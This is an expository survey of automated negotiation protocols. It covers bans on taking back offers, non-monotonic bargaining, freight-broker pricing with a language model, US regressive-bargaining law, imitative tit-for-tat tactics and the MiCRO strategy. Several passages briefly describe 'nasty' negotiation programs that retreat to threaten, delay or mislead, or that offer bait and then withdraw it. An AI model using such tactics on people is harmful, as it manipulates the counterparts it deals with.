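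Hazon and colleagues prove that the equilibrium deal is always one allowed by a known bargaining rule, Rational Compromise. The rule compares the two parties' favourite deals, then their top two, then their top three, until the lists share a deal. Ann's and Bob's top threes share deals 2 and 3. With contracts F, G and H, the rule selects G, as the Zeuthen strategy does. But it would still select G if G were worth only 4.1 to Ann and 2.1 to Bob, a Nash product of less than 9 against 32 for H, because it ignores how strongly each party prefers one deal to another.

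In an experiment with 150 people and ten sets of preferences, participants tended to reach the equilibrium deal even though they often departed from the equilibrium strategy. A program that followed the strategy did significantly better than the human negotiators.

### Where a ban on retreat has some support

In Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), two partners take turns contributing to a project until they have covered its cost. If they spend each contribution as soon as they make it, they may fail to complete a project that is worth more than it costs. If they instead commit to contributions and pay only once the commitments cover the cost, the outcome is efficient.

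An offer under the monotonic concession protocol resembles such a pledge, because Ann cannot withdraw it but gives up nothing unless she and Bob reach a deal. Among these models, the pledge version best supports binding offers, and it suggests that they should bind only if the talks succeed. The analogy is imperfect because partners who add money to a common fund don't have to accept or refuse each other's contributions.

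A ban on changing one's position can also affect which deal the parties reach. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2004) models two players who state claims, after which the player with the lower resistance to the other's claim may propose a compromise. If the players cannot revise their claims, they make compatible claims and reach the Nash bargaining solution. If they can revise them freely, they claim the maximum and reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. A designer who wants the Nash solution therefore has a reason to hold the parties to their first claims, but this rule would forbid concessions as well as retreats.

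## Does it help or hurt to forbid a party from taking back an offer?

The proof that the talks end depends on the ban on retreat. Without it, Ann could alternate between deals 1 and 2 forever.

The ban also makes an offer safe to rely on. Suppose Ann has offered deal 2 and Bob wants to hear another miller's price before he decides. If she cannot take the offer back, he knows he can get deal 2 or something better for as long as the talks last. Otherwise, he has to accept now or risk losing it.

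Without the ban, Ann could also make a concession to draw one from Bob, then take hers back. For example, she could move from deal 1 to deal 2, wait for Bob to move from deal 4 to deal 3, and then return to deal 1. Bob would now be offering her 50 instead of 25. She could also punish him by raising her demand whenever he does not concede.

Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva make the best-known argument against the ban in *Non-Monotonic-Offers Bargaining Protocol* (2004), but they accept that letting parties retreat from their offers is open to abuse. They mention "nasty" programs that retreat to threaten, delay or mislead, and irrational programs that move their offers up and down arbitrarily. Other programs may break off the talks when they see a retreat, taking it as a sign that the other side isn't serious.

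### When a deal loses value

Bargainers usually concede because refusals change their beliefs. A buyer who offers 10 dollars and hears the seller insist on 20 becomes less confident that 10 will be enough. Winoto and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes the deal's value to each side stays constant during the talks. Their example is a forecast of share prices, which is worth most to a trader before the stock market opens and nothing after it closes.

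The table shows one such negotiation with invented numbers. The forecast costs the seller 50 dollars to produce, and the parties alternate offers, with the buyer going first in each round.

| Round | Worth to the buyer | Buyer's bid | Seller's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | asks 130 |
| 2 | 95 | 80 | asks 115 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | asks 100 |
| 4 | 85 | 80 | asks 85 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | accepts |

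If the buyer could not lower its bid, it would have to bid at least 90 in round 4 for something worth 85, so it would walk out. If it can go back to 80 and then 75, the seller, who was about to ask 70, accepts in round 5. The buyer gains 5 dollars and the seller gains 25.

The monotonic concession protocol could be even harder on a party in this position, because whoever has conceded bears the risk that circumstances change. Suppose Ann has offered deal 3 and the price of wheat then rises so much that the deal would lose her money. She cannot withdraw the offer, and Bob can end the talks by proposing deal 3 himself.

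In Winoto and colleagues' model, the buyer chooses each bid by weighing the chance of acceptance against the gain. If *B* is what the item is worth to the buyer and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the seller accepts a bid of *x*, a buyer who ignores later rounds maximises *p*(*x*) · (*B* − *x*). The full model adds the gain expected from later rounds and a growing risk that the seller will leave.

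Suppose *B* is 90 and the buyer thinks the chance of acceptance rises evenly from 0 at 50 dollars to 1 at 100 dollars. The best bid is 70. If the seller refuses and the buyer concludes that no bid below 60 has any chance, the best bid rises to 75. If *B* instead falls to 80 and the buyer's beliefs don't change, the best bid drops to 65. If both changes happen, the best bid is still 70. Whether a rational buyer raises or lowers the bid depends on which change is larger.

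Their main theorem states that free retreat is at least as good as the ban for a bargainer who accepts any offer no worse than the one it would make next. Every bid that is legal under the ban is also legal without it, so a buyer who always picks the most promising bid cannot do worse with more bids to choose from. This holds only if the seller behaves the same way under both rules, and a seller who knows that bids can fall may well behave differently. Winoto (2007), in *Modified Bargaining Protocols for Automated Negotiation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledges that the analysis treats the other side's moves as probabilities rather than deliberate choices.

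Letting parties take back offers can lead to earlier agreement. Suppose both sides know that the buyer's deadline comes first and that the item is losing value for both. If the buyer cannot lower its bids, the seller's best plan is to wait for the buyer's deadline and then accept any bid that leaves the seller a profit. If bids can fall, the buyer can open high and lower its bid as the item loses value, which gives the seller a reason to settle early.

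### Simulated bargainers

Winoto and colleagues also tested free retreat in simulations with 100 buyer-seller pairs. The most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept both started between 50 and 85 dollars and rose to 100 by the end of a negotiation of up to 99 rounds. In this set-up only the seller can get stuck, because its minimum may rise above a price it has already asked for.

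The first test covered 480,000 negotiations in which all parties changed their prices by random steps and ignored the other side's moves. The joint surplus in the table is what the item was worth to the buyer minus the seller's minimum at the time of the sale, averaged over all negotiations, with breakdowns counted as zero.

| Type of seller | Joint surplus (dollars) | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Never retreats and never asks for less than 100 | 6.66 | 5.1% |
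| Never retreats but may go down to its current minimum | 7.10 | 19.6% |
| Retreats only when stuck | 10.05 | 2.1% |
| Also raises its price at random one time in ten | 10.11 | 6.7% |

The random price rises in the last row are a mild form of manipulation. Some simulated buyers accepted an offer as soon as it was worse than the previous one, so a sudden rise could push them into buying. The tactic barely raised the surplus but more than tripled the breakdowns.

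In the second test, of 720,000 negotiations, most parties reacted to each other, for instance by copying the other side's last move. The joint surplus averaged 8.37 dollars with the ban on taking back offers and 9.62 without it. With the ban, 35 percent of the negotiations failed, and without it none did.

The set-up favours letting parties take back offers. Both parties' limits always meet at 100 dollars by the end, so two bargainers who can retreat as their limits rise can always find a deal. Winoto and colleagues also assumed that starting again would be very expensive, so a seller who got stuck could not try again. They left out programs that break off talks when they see a retreat. Winoto adds that if the parties' limits stay flat during the talks, there is no reason to allow retreat.

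### Less rational bargainers

The theorem assumes a buyer who maximises expected gain, but none of the simulated parties did. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, summarise the 2005 journal version of Winoto and colleagues' work as showing that the gains from free retreat shrink as bargainers become less rational. The 2004 figures fit this only loosely. The random bargainers do not seem more rational than those who reacted to each other, yet free retreat raised the surplus by at least 42 percent among the random bargainers and by only 15 percent among the others.

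How a bargainer uses the freedom to take back offers seems to matter more than having it. Winoto and colleagues originally stated a second theorem that extends the result to parties who also accept an offer when they expect the next one to be worse. Winoto's thesis restricts the theorem to "benevolent" agents, because greedy or irrational agents can exploit such parties, and because some bargainers will go back and forth several times hoping the other side will panic. This slows talks so much that far fewer succeed before the deadline.

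The thesis suggests limiting how often a party may change direction. A buyer might raise its bids, lower them once, and after that only raise them. This would let a stuck bargainer recover and still guarantee that the negotiation ends. With *m* possible prices, a party could change its offer at most 3(*m* − 1) times, compared with *m* − 1 if it could never take back an offer. A nasty program could still make an attractive offer as bait and then use its one retreat to withdraw it.

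### Retreating by accident

A program can also take back an offer without its designer intending it. Designers often combine several tactics by taking a weighted average of the prices the tactics produce. Richter, Klusch and Kowalczyk show in *Monotonic Mixing of Decision Strategies for Agent-based Bargaining* that the averaged offer can be worse for the other party than the previous one, even when every tactic only ever concedes and the weights never change.

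In their example, a buyer averages the offers from two tactics. One raises its price steadily with time. The other imitates the seller by adding the seller's last concession to the buyer's last offer. The buyer has offered 10, and the seller has come down from 30 to 20. The time tactic gives 11 and the imitative tactic gives 10 + 10 = 20, so the buyer offers 15.50. The seller then comes down by only 1, to 19. The time tactic now gives 12 and the imitative tactic gives 15.50 + 1 = 16.50. The average is 14.25, so the buyer takes back 1.25.

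The seller's big first concession had pulled the buyer well ahead of its time curve, and when the seller slowed down, the curve pulled the buyer back. In general, if *x* is the buyer's last offer, *T* the time tactic's next price, *c* the seller's last concession and γ the weight on the time tactic, the buyer retreats whenever

γ · (*x* − *T*) > (1 − γ) · *c*

If the seller also imitates, it copies part of the other party's retreat, and each can cause the other to retreat further. Richter and colleagues found that this delays agreement and could prevent it if the parties have different deadlines.

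In simulated bargaining over a single price with a deadline of 20 rounds, no negotiation contained a retreat when both parties' time tactics held firm until late. When one party's time tactic conceded early and the other's late, between 30 and 100 percent of negotiations contained one, depending on the weights and the kind of imitation. Mixed strategies are also hard to tune. In a negotiation over two issues, raising one of the seller's weights from 0.10 to 0.12 changed both parties' final utility by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

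The obvious fix is to repeat the last offer whenever the average falls below it. Richter and colleagues object that the buyer may then stand still for a long time, and the seller may leave. This fix would be even riskier under the monotonic concession protocol because of its standstill rule.

The buyer can mix the tactics in two other ways. In the first method, the imitative tactic builds on its own imaginary series of offers instead of the buyer's actual offers. That series had reached 20, so after the seller's small concession it rises to 21, and the average with the time tactic's 12 is 16.50. As long as the seller does not retreat, both series only rise, so their average does too if the weights stay fixed. In the second method, the buyer averages the concessions instead of the prices. The time tactic and the seller have each moved by 1, so the buyer adds 1 to 15.50, which also gives 16.50.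 This method works even when the weights change during the talks. With either method, the buyer can still copy a retreat by the seller unless the designer forbids the imitative part to go backward.

In simulations with two issues, both parties did better with the new methods in many settings, and the gain was largest when the buyer bargained hard. In other settings, the new methods only shifted utility away from a party that had been benefiting from its accidental retreats.

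### Freight prices that change during the talks

A freight broker finds trucking companies, called carriers, to move other firms' goods, and tries to pay them as little as possible. The broker's pricing software estimates a minimum rate and a target rate for each load and may revise them at any time. Nguyen and colleagues cite the 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, when diesel futures rose 14 percent in a day and brokers had to revise their targets partway through hundreds of negotiations.

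Their program raises its offer from the minimum toward the target along a time-dependent curve with the shape parameter *e*. In round *t* of *T* it offers

minimum + (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/*e*</sup> · (target − minimum)

It sets *e* to 3 divided by the gap between minimum and target, with the gap measured as a percentage of the minimum. The less room a broker has, the earlier it therefore concedes.

Suppose the minimum is 2,000 dollars, the target is 2,060 and there are ten rounds. The gap is 3 percent, so *e* is 1 and the offer in round 3 is 2,018. The target then jumps to 2,180, which widens the gap to 9 percent and lowers *e* to one third. The formula gives about 2,011.50 for round 4. The broker can afford to pay more, but its offer has fallen because the new curve rises so slowly at first. A carrier would probably take this as bad faith.

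Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, which they call anchor-and-resume, works as follows.

1. If the last offer is already above the new target, the broker repeats it.
2. Otherwise, the program works out how far the last offer lies along the new range. Here it is 18 dollars out of 180, or 0.1.
3. It finds the point on the new curve that corresponds to this offer, 10 · 0.1<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 4.64 rounds, and rounds up to 5.
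4. The broker offers what the new curve gives for round 5, which is 2,022.50, and moves one step along the curve in each later round, never going above the target.

In round 5 the broker offers what the curve gives for round 6, about 2,038.90, and reaches the target in round 9. Rounding up ensures that the first offer after the change is at least as high as the last one before it, and the curve never falls after that. The same is true of any later change, so the broker never has to lower its offer, however many times the price is updated.

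Nguyen and colleagues tested the method against five scripted types of carrier in simulated negotiations of up to ten rounds. The target changed once, at random, in each negotiation. They ran each strategy in 21,000 negotiations. Savings are the share the broker kept of the range between the highest and lowest acceptable rates, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Broker's strategy | Agreements | Savings | Retreats per negotiation |
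|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed curve, *e* = 0.6 | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.074 |
| Fixed curve, *e* = 1 | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.165 |
| Fixed curve, *e* = 2 | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.262 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0 |
| Anchor-and-resume | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0 |

Anchor-and-resume never retreated, but it reached the fewest agreements and saved no more than the plain straight line. The fixed curves retreated when the target fell. The test doesn't show whether those retreats did any harm, because the carriers were scripted to walk out over offers that were too low or talks that had stalled, but not over an offer that had dropped. The strategies also differed in both the shape of the curve and whether they could retreat, so the comparison can't show the effect of the ban alone.

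The harm is easiest to see when the target falls below what the broker has already offered, so the broker has to hold its offer. This happened in 3.2 percent of the negotiations, and only 29.7 percent of those ended in a deal. It affected nearly a quarter of the loads with a 1 percent spread and none with a spread above 7 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues also let a language model with 20 billion parameters set the broker's prices in 2,250 negotiations. They did not instruct it to avoid retreating, and it retreated an average of 2.64 times per negotiation. It reached agreement 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for anchor-and-resume on the same kinds of load, a difference that could be due to chance. Its savings were lower, 0.642 compared with 0.690. When language models played the carriers instead, anchor-and-resume reached agreement in 75.8 percent of 6,750 negotiations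 and again never retreated.

### Regressive bargaining in US labour law

American labour lawyers call it regressive bargaining when an employer or a union replaces a proposal with one that is worse for the other side. The law does not forbid this outright, but according to the National Law Review, attorneys at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining, consider it potentially unlawful if the party means to prevent any agreement. Withdrawing terms that both sides have tentatively accepted can also be evidence of bad faith.

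In the case the attorneys considered, union members voted down the employer's final offer, and the union then made new demands and reopened points the two sides had already settled. The employer filed a charge, but the attorneys concluded that the union had not bargained in bad faith.

Employers have lost cases over regressive proposals. In a dispute over a contract that expired in March 2010, the NLRB upheld a judge's finding that an employer had broken its legal duty to bargain, in part by presenting a regressive proposal. The employer had also put its final offer into effect before the talks reached a genuine deadlock. In another NLRB case, an employer announced in April 2013 that negotiations would change because the union had filed charges. The next day it made a proposal with three regressive terms, one of which deleted the contract's arbitration clause.

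Employers also may not declare a deadlock and then impose terms that their earlier offers did not include, according to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can ask why a party went back on a proposal, but the referee of a monotonic concession protocol sees only the offers. The rule against taking back an offer would therefore have stopped both the union whose members had rejected a contract and the employer who seemed to be retaliating.

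## How does tit-for-tat work when the moves are offers?

Even without a referee, a party can discourage the other side from taking back offers by answering every move in kind. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, is best known from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, attribute the strategy's success in such games to never defecting first, retaliating when the other side defects, and forgiving after retaliating once.

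Copying is harder in bargaining than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has only two possible moves. A seller who has asked 110 euros can come down by 1 euro or by 30, and both count as concessions. A concession also changes Ann's utility by one amount and Bob's by another, and each of them sees only their own change. After the opening offers neither side has conceded anything, so two bargainers who only copied would repeat their offers forever or, under the monotonic concession protocol, reach the conflict deal in round 2. To avoid this, at least one of them has to concede unprompted.

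### Three ways to copy a price

Faratin and colleagues gave programs three imitative tactics for negotiating a single number, such as a price. They intended the tactics for a negotiator who is under little pressure to reach an agreement and wants protection from exploitation. Let *x* be the imitator's last offer, *y*<sub>1</sub> the other side's latest offer and *y*<sub>0</sub> the one before it.

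*Relative tit-for-tat* copies the percentage by which the other side has moved:

*x′* = *x* · *y*<sub>0</sub> / *y*<sub>1</sub>

If a buyer raises a bid from 120 to 140 dollars, a seller who last asked 200 now asks 200 · 120/140, or about 171.

*Random absolute tit-for-tat* copies the amount and adds a random term:

*x′* = *x* + (*y*<sub>0</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub>) ± *R*

The same seller comes down by 20 to 180, plus or minus *R*, a random whole number between 0 and a maximum set by the designer. Hou's *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation* adds *R* for a buyer and subtracts it for a seller, so *R* always enlarges the concession. Faratin and colleagues included *R* to help programs escape from local minima. Without *R*, two exact copiers that had both stopped conceding would never start again.

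*Averaged tit-for-tat* looks back over a window of several moves. If *w* is the offer that the other side made γ turns before its latest one,

*x′* = *x* · *w* / *y*<sub>1</sub>

If γ is 3 and the buyer has bid 100, 110, 120 and 130, the seller lowers its price from 200 to 200 · 100/130, or about 154. If γ is 1, the tactic is the same as relative tit-for-tat.

All three formulas keep offers within the imitator's own range, so a seller never asks for less than its reservation price. Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019) write in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* that the imitative tactics are the only ones in Faratin and colleagues' set that do not rely on a known deadline. This is useful in businesses like the one they study, the sale of unpaid invoices, where the pressure on both sides keeps changing.

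Lee and Chang (2008), in *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, trace two of the tactics for a seller who opens at 300 dollars against a buyer who opens at 100 and adds 10 in every round. The table also includes the absolute tactic without its random term. The seller makes the first offer in each round and lowers the price by 10 dollars at a time until the buyer has made enough bids to copy.

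| Round | Seller, relative | Seller, absolute | Seller, averaged (γ = 3) | Buyer's planned bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 290 | 290 | 290 | 110 |
| 3 | 264 | 280 | 280 | 120 |
| 4 | 242 | 270 | 270 | 130 |
| 5 | 223 | 260 | 208 | 140 |
| 6 | 207 | 250 | 163 | 150 |
| 7 | 193 | 240 | 130 (accepted) | 160 |
| 8 | 181 | 230 | | 170 |
| 9 | 171 (accepted) | 220 | | 180 |
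| 10 | | 210 | | 190 |
| 11 | | 200 (accepted) | | 200 |

The averaged tactic does worst, and its name is misleading. In every round, the formula applies the buyer's whole change over three rounds, so the seller answers most of the buyer's steps three times. A real average would use the cube root of 100/130, which lowers a price of 200 to about 183 instead of 154. With a reservation price of 150, the seller would have stopped there in round 7. Lee and Chang prove that, against an opponent who never retreats, the averaged tactic eventually gives away more in each round than the relative tactic, for both buyers and sellers. Bahrammirzaee, Chohra and Madani, in *An Adaptive Approach for Decision Making Tactics in Automated Negotiation*, later built a new version around the percentage of change, intended to make programs more prudent when they know little about the other side.

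### Where copying leads

The final prices in the table depend very little on how the buyer bargained. Suppose a seller opens at 100 euros and a buyer at 40, with no lags or limits. If the seller copies amounts, the seller takes off one euro for every euro the buyer adds, so the two offers always add up to 140. They meet at 70, the arithmetic mean of the opening offers.

If the seller copies percentages, then whenever the buyer multiplies the bid by 1.1, the seller divides the price by 1.1. The product of the two offers therefore stays at 100 · 40 = 4,000, and they meet at the price whose square is 4,000, which is about 63. This is the geometric mean. With opening offers *a* and *b*, the two meeting points are

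(*a* + *b*) / 2 for amounts, and √(*a* · *b*) for percentages.

Even if only one side copies, the size of the other's steps doesn't change the price, as long as the other side keeps conceding until the offers meet. Lee and Chang call it surprising that a relative imitator's price depends on only two of the other side's bids, the first and a recent one. In their example the seller starts copying from 290, so the constant product of the offers is 29,000. Its square root is about 170, and the sale took place at 171. Because the price depends so much on the opening offers, an exaggerated opening is an advantage against an imitator.

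Copying percentages of a price favours the buyer, whichever side does the copying, because the geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean. Ten euros is a larger share of a low bid than of a high asking price. Lee and Chang's seller has come down 100 dollars, to 200, when the buyer has come up only 45, to 145.

Faratin and colleagues found this effect by accident. In their simulations, buyers did better than sellers with every tactic, though the set-up should have treated them alike. They suspected the relative and averaged tactics. When they replaced the imitative programs with time-dependent ones, the gap shrank. The rest of the gap disappeared when they chose at random which side made the first offer.

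The buyer's advantage also depends on the zero point from which offers are measured. Suppose the bicycle cost the seller 30 euros and the two haggle over the margin above that cost. Their openings of 100 and 40 become 70 and 10, and they meet at a margin of about 26, which is a price of about 56 instead of 63. Copying amounts gives 70 euros with either starting point.

The averaged tactic has a meeting point too. If the buyer moves in small steps, a seller using the tactic with a window of three keeps the asking price times the cube of the bid roughly constant, so an opening ask of 100 euros and an opening bid of 40 lead to a price of about 50. If the buyer used the tactic instead, the price would be about 80.

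If Ann copies percentages of her own utility instead of a price, the loss always falls on her. Lee and Chang show this for negotiations where the two parties' utilities add up to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 100, Ann opens by demanding 80, and Bob opens by offering her 20. The product of her demand and his offer is 1,600, so they meet where she gets its square root, 40, and Bob gets 60.

### Four ways to return a favour

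When two sides negotiate only a price, what one gives up the other gains, but this is no longer true when they negotiate several issues. Suppose Ann and Bob are settling a price and a delivery schedule, each on a sliding scale, and want opposite things on both. The price is worth 80 of Ann's 100 points and the schedule 20, while Bob's values are the reverse. The deal with the largest Nash product gives Ann her price and Bob his schedule, so each gets 80 points.

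Both open by demanding everything. Bob then gives way on half the price, so he loses 10 and Ann gains 40. Baarslag and colleagues point out that Ann can measure his concession by either number, and can size her reply by either her own loss or Bob's gain. The table shows where each combination leads if she always picks the best package for Bob at that level.

| Ann measures Bob's concession by | She matches it with | Her next offer, to her | Her next offer, to Bob |
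|---|---|---|---|
| Her gain, 40 | A loss to herself | 60 | 85 |
| Her gain, 40 | A gain for Bob | 90 | 40 |
| His loss, 10 | A loss to herself | 90 | 40 |
| His loss, 10 | A gain for Bob | 97.5 | 10 |

Ann gives up between 2.5 and 40 points in return for the same concession from Bob, depending on the method. The middle rows match only because the parties' interests are mirror images. The first method requires only Ann's own utilities. The other three require an opponent model, an estimate of Bob's preferences learned from his offers, which Baarslag and colleagues consider inherently unreliable. Their program, the Nice Tit for Tat agent, therefore measures both concessions in its own utility.

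### Why plain mirroring settles for half

A negotiator who measures concessions in her own utility can settle for too little. Ann's opening demand is worth 100 to her and Bob's opening offer is worth 0. If she gives up exactly as much as his offers bring her, her demand and the value of his offer always add up to 100, so she accepts as soon as he offers her 50, which is again the arithmetic mean, now on her own scale. Bob can offer her 50 by giving up only 12.5 points, which leaves him with 87.5, although they could have had 80 each. Baarslag and colleagues call a program that bargains this way far too nice.

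Ann gets at least half by this method, and she may do better if Bob mirrors her too. Lee and Chang simulated 26,244 negotiations over two issues in which both sides copied the amounts by which their own utilities changed. In those that ended in a deal, the two sides averaged 0.633 and 0.631 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Chang reason that over several issues each side can look for packages that lower its own utility a little and raise the other's a lot. Mirroring allows this, but an opponent who doesn't want to share the gains can keep most of them.

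### The Nice Tit for Tat agent

The Nice Tit for Tat agent aims for the Nash point, the deal with the largest Nash product, instead of half. If it bargained for Ann, it would answer each of Bob's offers as follows.

1. It updates its opponent model by Bayesian learning. In the version of this method that Buron and colleagues describe, the program starts with a fixed number of guesses about Bob's utility function. Each guess gives every issue a weight and a simple shape, in which the value rises steadily, falls steadily or peaks somewhere in between. Bob's offers make some guesses more probable, and the estimate is the average of all the guesses, weighted by their probabilities.
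2. It uses the estimate and its own utilities to locate the Nash point. If the estimate is right, this is the deal worth 80 to each.
3. It works out how far Bob has come towards that point. An offer worth 56 to Ann has covered 70 percent of the way from 0 to 80.
4. It covers the same share of the distance from its own side. Ann's demand has 20 points to fall from 100 to 80, so the program lowers it by 14, to 86.
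5. Among the packages worth about 86 to Ann, it proposes the one that the model rates highest for Bob.

When Bob's opening is worth 0 to Ann, the demand in step 4 is

*u* = 100 − (100 − *N*) · *v* / *N*

where *v* is what Bob's latest offer is worth to her and *N* is what she would get at the Nash point. If Bob goes on to offer her 80, her demand also falls to 80 and they agree. She gives up 20 points of her own utility in exchange for 80, but since Bob's offers cost him only 20 points of his, the exchange is even.

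Step 1 assumes that Bob concedes at a roughly constant rate, because the program cannot observe how many points he loses with each move. Giving way on a quarter of the price, for instance, loses him 5 points if the price matters little to him and 20 if it is his main concern. A program that assumes steps of about 5 points will estimate that he cares more about the schedule. That estimate is wrong if Bob cares most about the price but has made one large concession.

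Such errors matter because step 2 uses the opponent model that the program avoided when measuring concessions. If the program puts the Nash point at 60 for Ann when it is really at 80, an offer worth 60 to her appears to have reached the Nash point, and the program lowers her demand to 60.

The program accepts the opponent's latest offer if its own next offer would be worse for itself. If a gap remains and time is running short, it accepts an offer only if it predicts no better one in the time left. The program reached the finals of the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition but did not take one of the top places.

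### When copying keeps to the monotonic rule

Over a single price, an exact copier obeys the monotonic rule as long as the other side does. If the buyer never lowers a bid, a seller who copies either amounts or percentages never raises the price. But if the buyer lowers a bid from 140 to 130, a relative imitator raises its price from 171 to about 184. An averaged imitator can still concede after a lowered bid, because it compares only the two ends of its window. After bids of 100, 120 and 110, a seller with a window of two still lowers the price.

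If the protocol forbids retreats, a tit-for-tat agent never has one to copy. Under alternating offers, the designer has to decide whether the agent should answer a retreat with a retreat, and the software library NegMAS contains examples of both choices. Its *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator* does not punish retreats unless the user turns punishment on, while its *KindConcessionRecommender* by default responds to a retreat by raising the lower limit on its own utility.

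The random term in the absolute tactic is harmless if it always enlarges the concession, as in Hou's version. Lee and Chang instead let it take whichever sign favors the imitator. A seller could then lower the price by 10 dollars to match the buyer's concession, add a random 15, and so raise the price by 5 overall.

When a negotiation covers several issues, a tit-for-tat player can lower its own utility without making the other side a better offer, as Ann found when she proposed daily deliveries to a baker with a large storeroom. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) describes the monotonic concession protocol as requiring each offer to have less utility than the last and the parties to disclose how they value each issue. If that means the proposer's own utility, a program that matches its opponent's concessions, measured in its own utility, obeys the rule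 as long as the opponent keeps conceding. Under the usual definition, the program must also avoid dominated offers, which requires a good model of its opponent.

The Nice Tit for Tat agent can break even the looser rule, because its estimate of the Nash point changes during the talks. Suppose it negotiates for Ann and estimates that the Nash point is worth 60 to her. When Bob's offer is worth 50 to her, the agent demands about 67. Bob then improves his offer to 52, but the agent revises its estimate to 80, so its demand rises to 87 even though Bob has conceded. This was legal in the competition, which used alternating offers, but a designer who wanted to enter the agent in a monotonic concession protocol would have to make it repeat its last offer in such cases.

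Holding an offer is risky because of the standstill rule, but two copiers can reach agreement if one of them makes a single unprompted concession. In the original negotiation over four deals, suppose Ann moves from deal 1 to deal 2 in round 2 while Bob repeats deal 4. In round 3 Bob copies her step by moving to deal 3, and Ann copies his standstill. In round 4 Ann copies his step and they agree on deal 3, which gives her 50 and Bob 75. If both had made a first concession in round 2, their offers would have crossed in round 3 and each would have expected 62.5. A partner who is not a copier can safely stand still for one round after conceding, because Ann spends that round copying the concession. If the partner stands still again in the next round, Ann does too, and both get the conflict deal.

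## What if concessions are counted instead of measured?

To match concessions by size, a party has to measure them. If Ann measures them in her own utility, a clever opponent can keep most of the gains. Any other measure requires an estimate of Bob's preferences, which may be wrong. The computer scientist Dave de Jonge designed a strategy that doesn't measure concessions, called MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers). Whenever the other side makes an offer it has not made before, MiCRO replies with a new offer, whatever the size of the other side's concession. De Jonge introduced the strategy in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022) and proved its main properties in *Theoretical Properties of the MiCRO Negotiation Strategy* (2024).

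MiCRO negotiates by alternating offers. Before the negotiation begins, it ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself. Let *m* be the number of different offers it has made and *n* the number of different offers it has received. On each turn, it follows these rules from *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*.

1. If *m* ≤ *n*, it is ready to concede, and its limit is the next deal on its list. If *m* > *n*, its limit is the last new deal it proposed.
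2. It accepts the other side's latest offer if that offer is at least as good for it as its limit and its reservation value.
3. Otherwise, if it is ready to concede, it proposes the next deal on its list, unless that deal is below its reservation value.
4. In all other cases it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.

The table follows Ann and Bob through the original four deals when both use MiCRO and Ann opens.

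| Turn | Limit (own utility) | Other side's offer is worth | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | | proposes deal 1 |
| Bob | 100 | 25 | proposes deal 4 |
| Ann | 75 | 25 | proposes deal 2 |
| Bob | 75 | 50 | proposes deal 3 |
| Ann | 50 | 50 | accepts deal 3 |

Ann gets 50 and Bob gets 75. If Bob opens, they settle on deal 2 instead, and Ann gets 75 and Bob gets 50. The party that opens does worse here because it is always the first to reach its third-best deal.

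### Ranks in place of utilities

MiCRO needs only Ann's ranking of the deals. She doesn't have to decide whether deal 1 is worth twice as much as deal 3, and she needs no information about Bob. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes MiCRO as similar to tit-for-tat, because it answers every concession it detects with the smallest concession it can make.

Counting concessions protects Ann from the opponent who beat plain mirroring. In the negotiation over price and delivery, if Ann had mirrored Bob when he gave up 10 points on the price, she would have lowered her demand from 100 to 60. Suppose each issue has eleven settings, from everything Ann wants to everything Bob wants, which makes 121 packages. If Ann played MiCRO, she would answer Bob's move with her second-best package, worth 98 to her. If both play MiCRO, they settle after about 20 offers each on the only package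 worth at least 80 to both, in which Ann gets her price and Bob gets his schedule. The Nice Tit for Tat agent aims for the same package but needs an opponent model to find it.

Counting also has a drawback, because a large concession gets no more in return than a trivial one. If Bob makes a large concession early to speed up the talks, Ann still moves down only one place.

The result also depends on how many deals are on the list. Take the three contracts F, G and H, worth 10, 8 and 4 to Ann and 2, 5 and 8 to Bob. Two MiCRO players agree on G. Now add two variants of F, worth 9.9 and 9.8 to Ann and 1.9 and 1.8 to Bob. F is better than either variant for both players, but the variants give Ann two more offers to make before she reaches G, and Bob has to match them with offers of his own. He offers H, then G, then F, which Ann accepts. She now gets 10 and he gets 2, whichever of them opens.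 Whoever draws up the list can therefore favor one side without changing anyone's preferences. The Zeuthen strategy would still lead to G, because it compares products of utilities, which don't depend on how many other deals there are.

### The balance set

De Jonge uses the name "balance set" for the deals on which two MiCRO players can settle. Rational Compromise selects the same deals. This rule, which Hazon and colleagues linked to a protocol without repeated offers, extends both parties' lists of favourites one deal at a time until the lists overlap. Let *r*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *r*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) be the places of deal *x* on Ann's and Bob's lists, with 1 for the best. The balance set contains the deals for which the larger of the two numbers is as small as possible.

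In the original example, the balance set contains deals 2 and 3, the two outcomes that MiCRO reached. With F, G and H, it contains only G. Negotiators who may not repeat offers reach a deal in the balance set by reasoning backward from the last deal on the list, whereas MiCRO players reach one without knowing each other's rankings.

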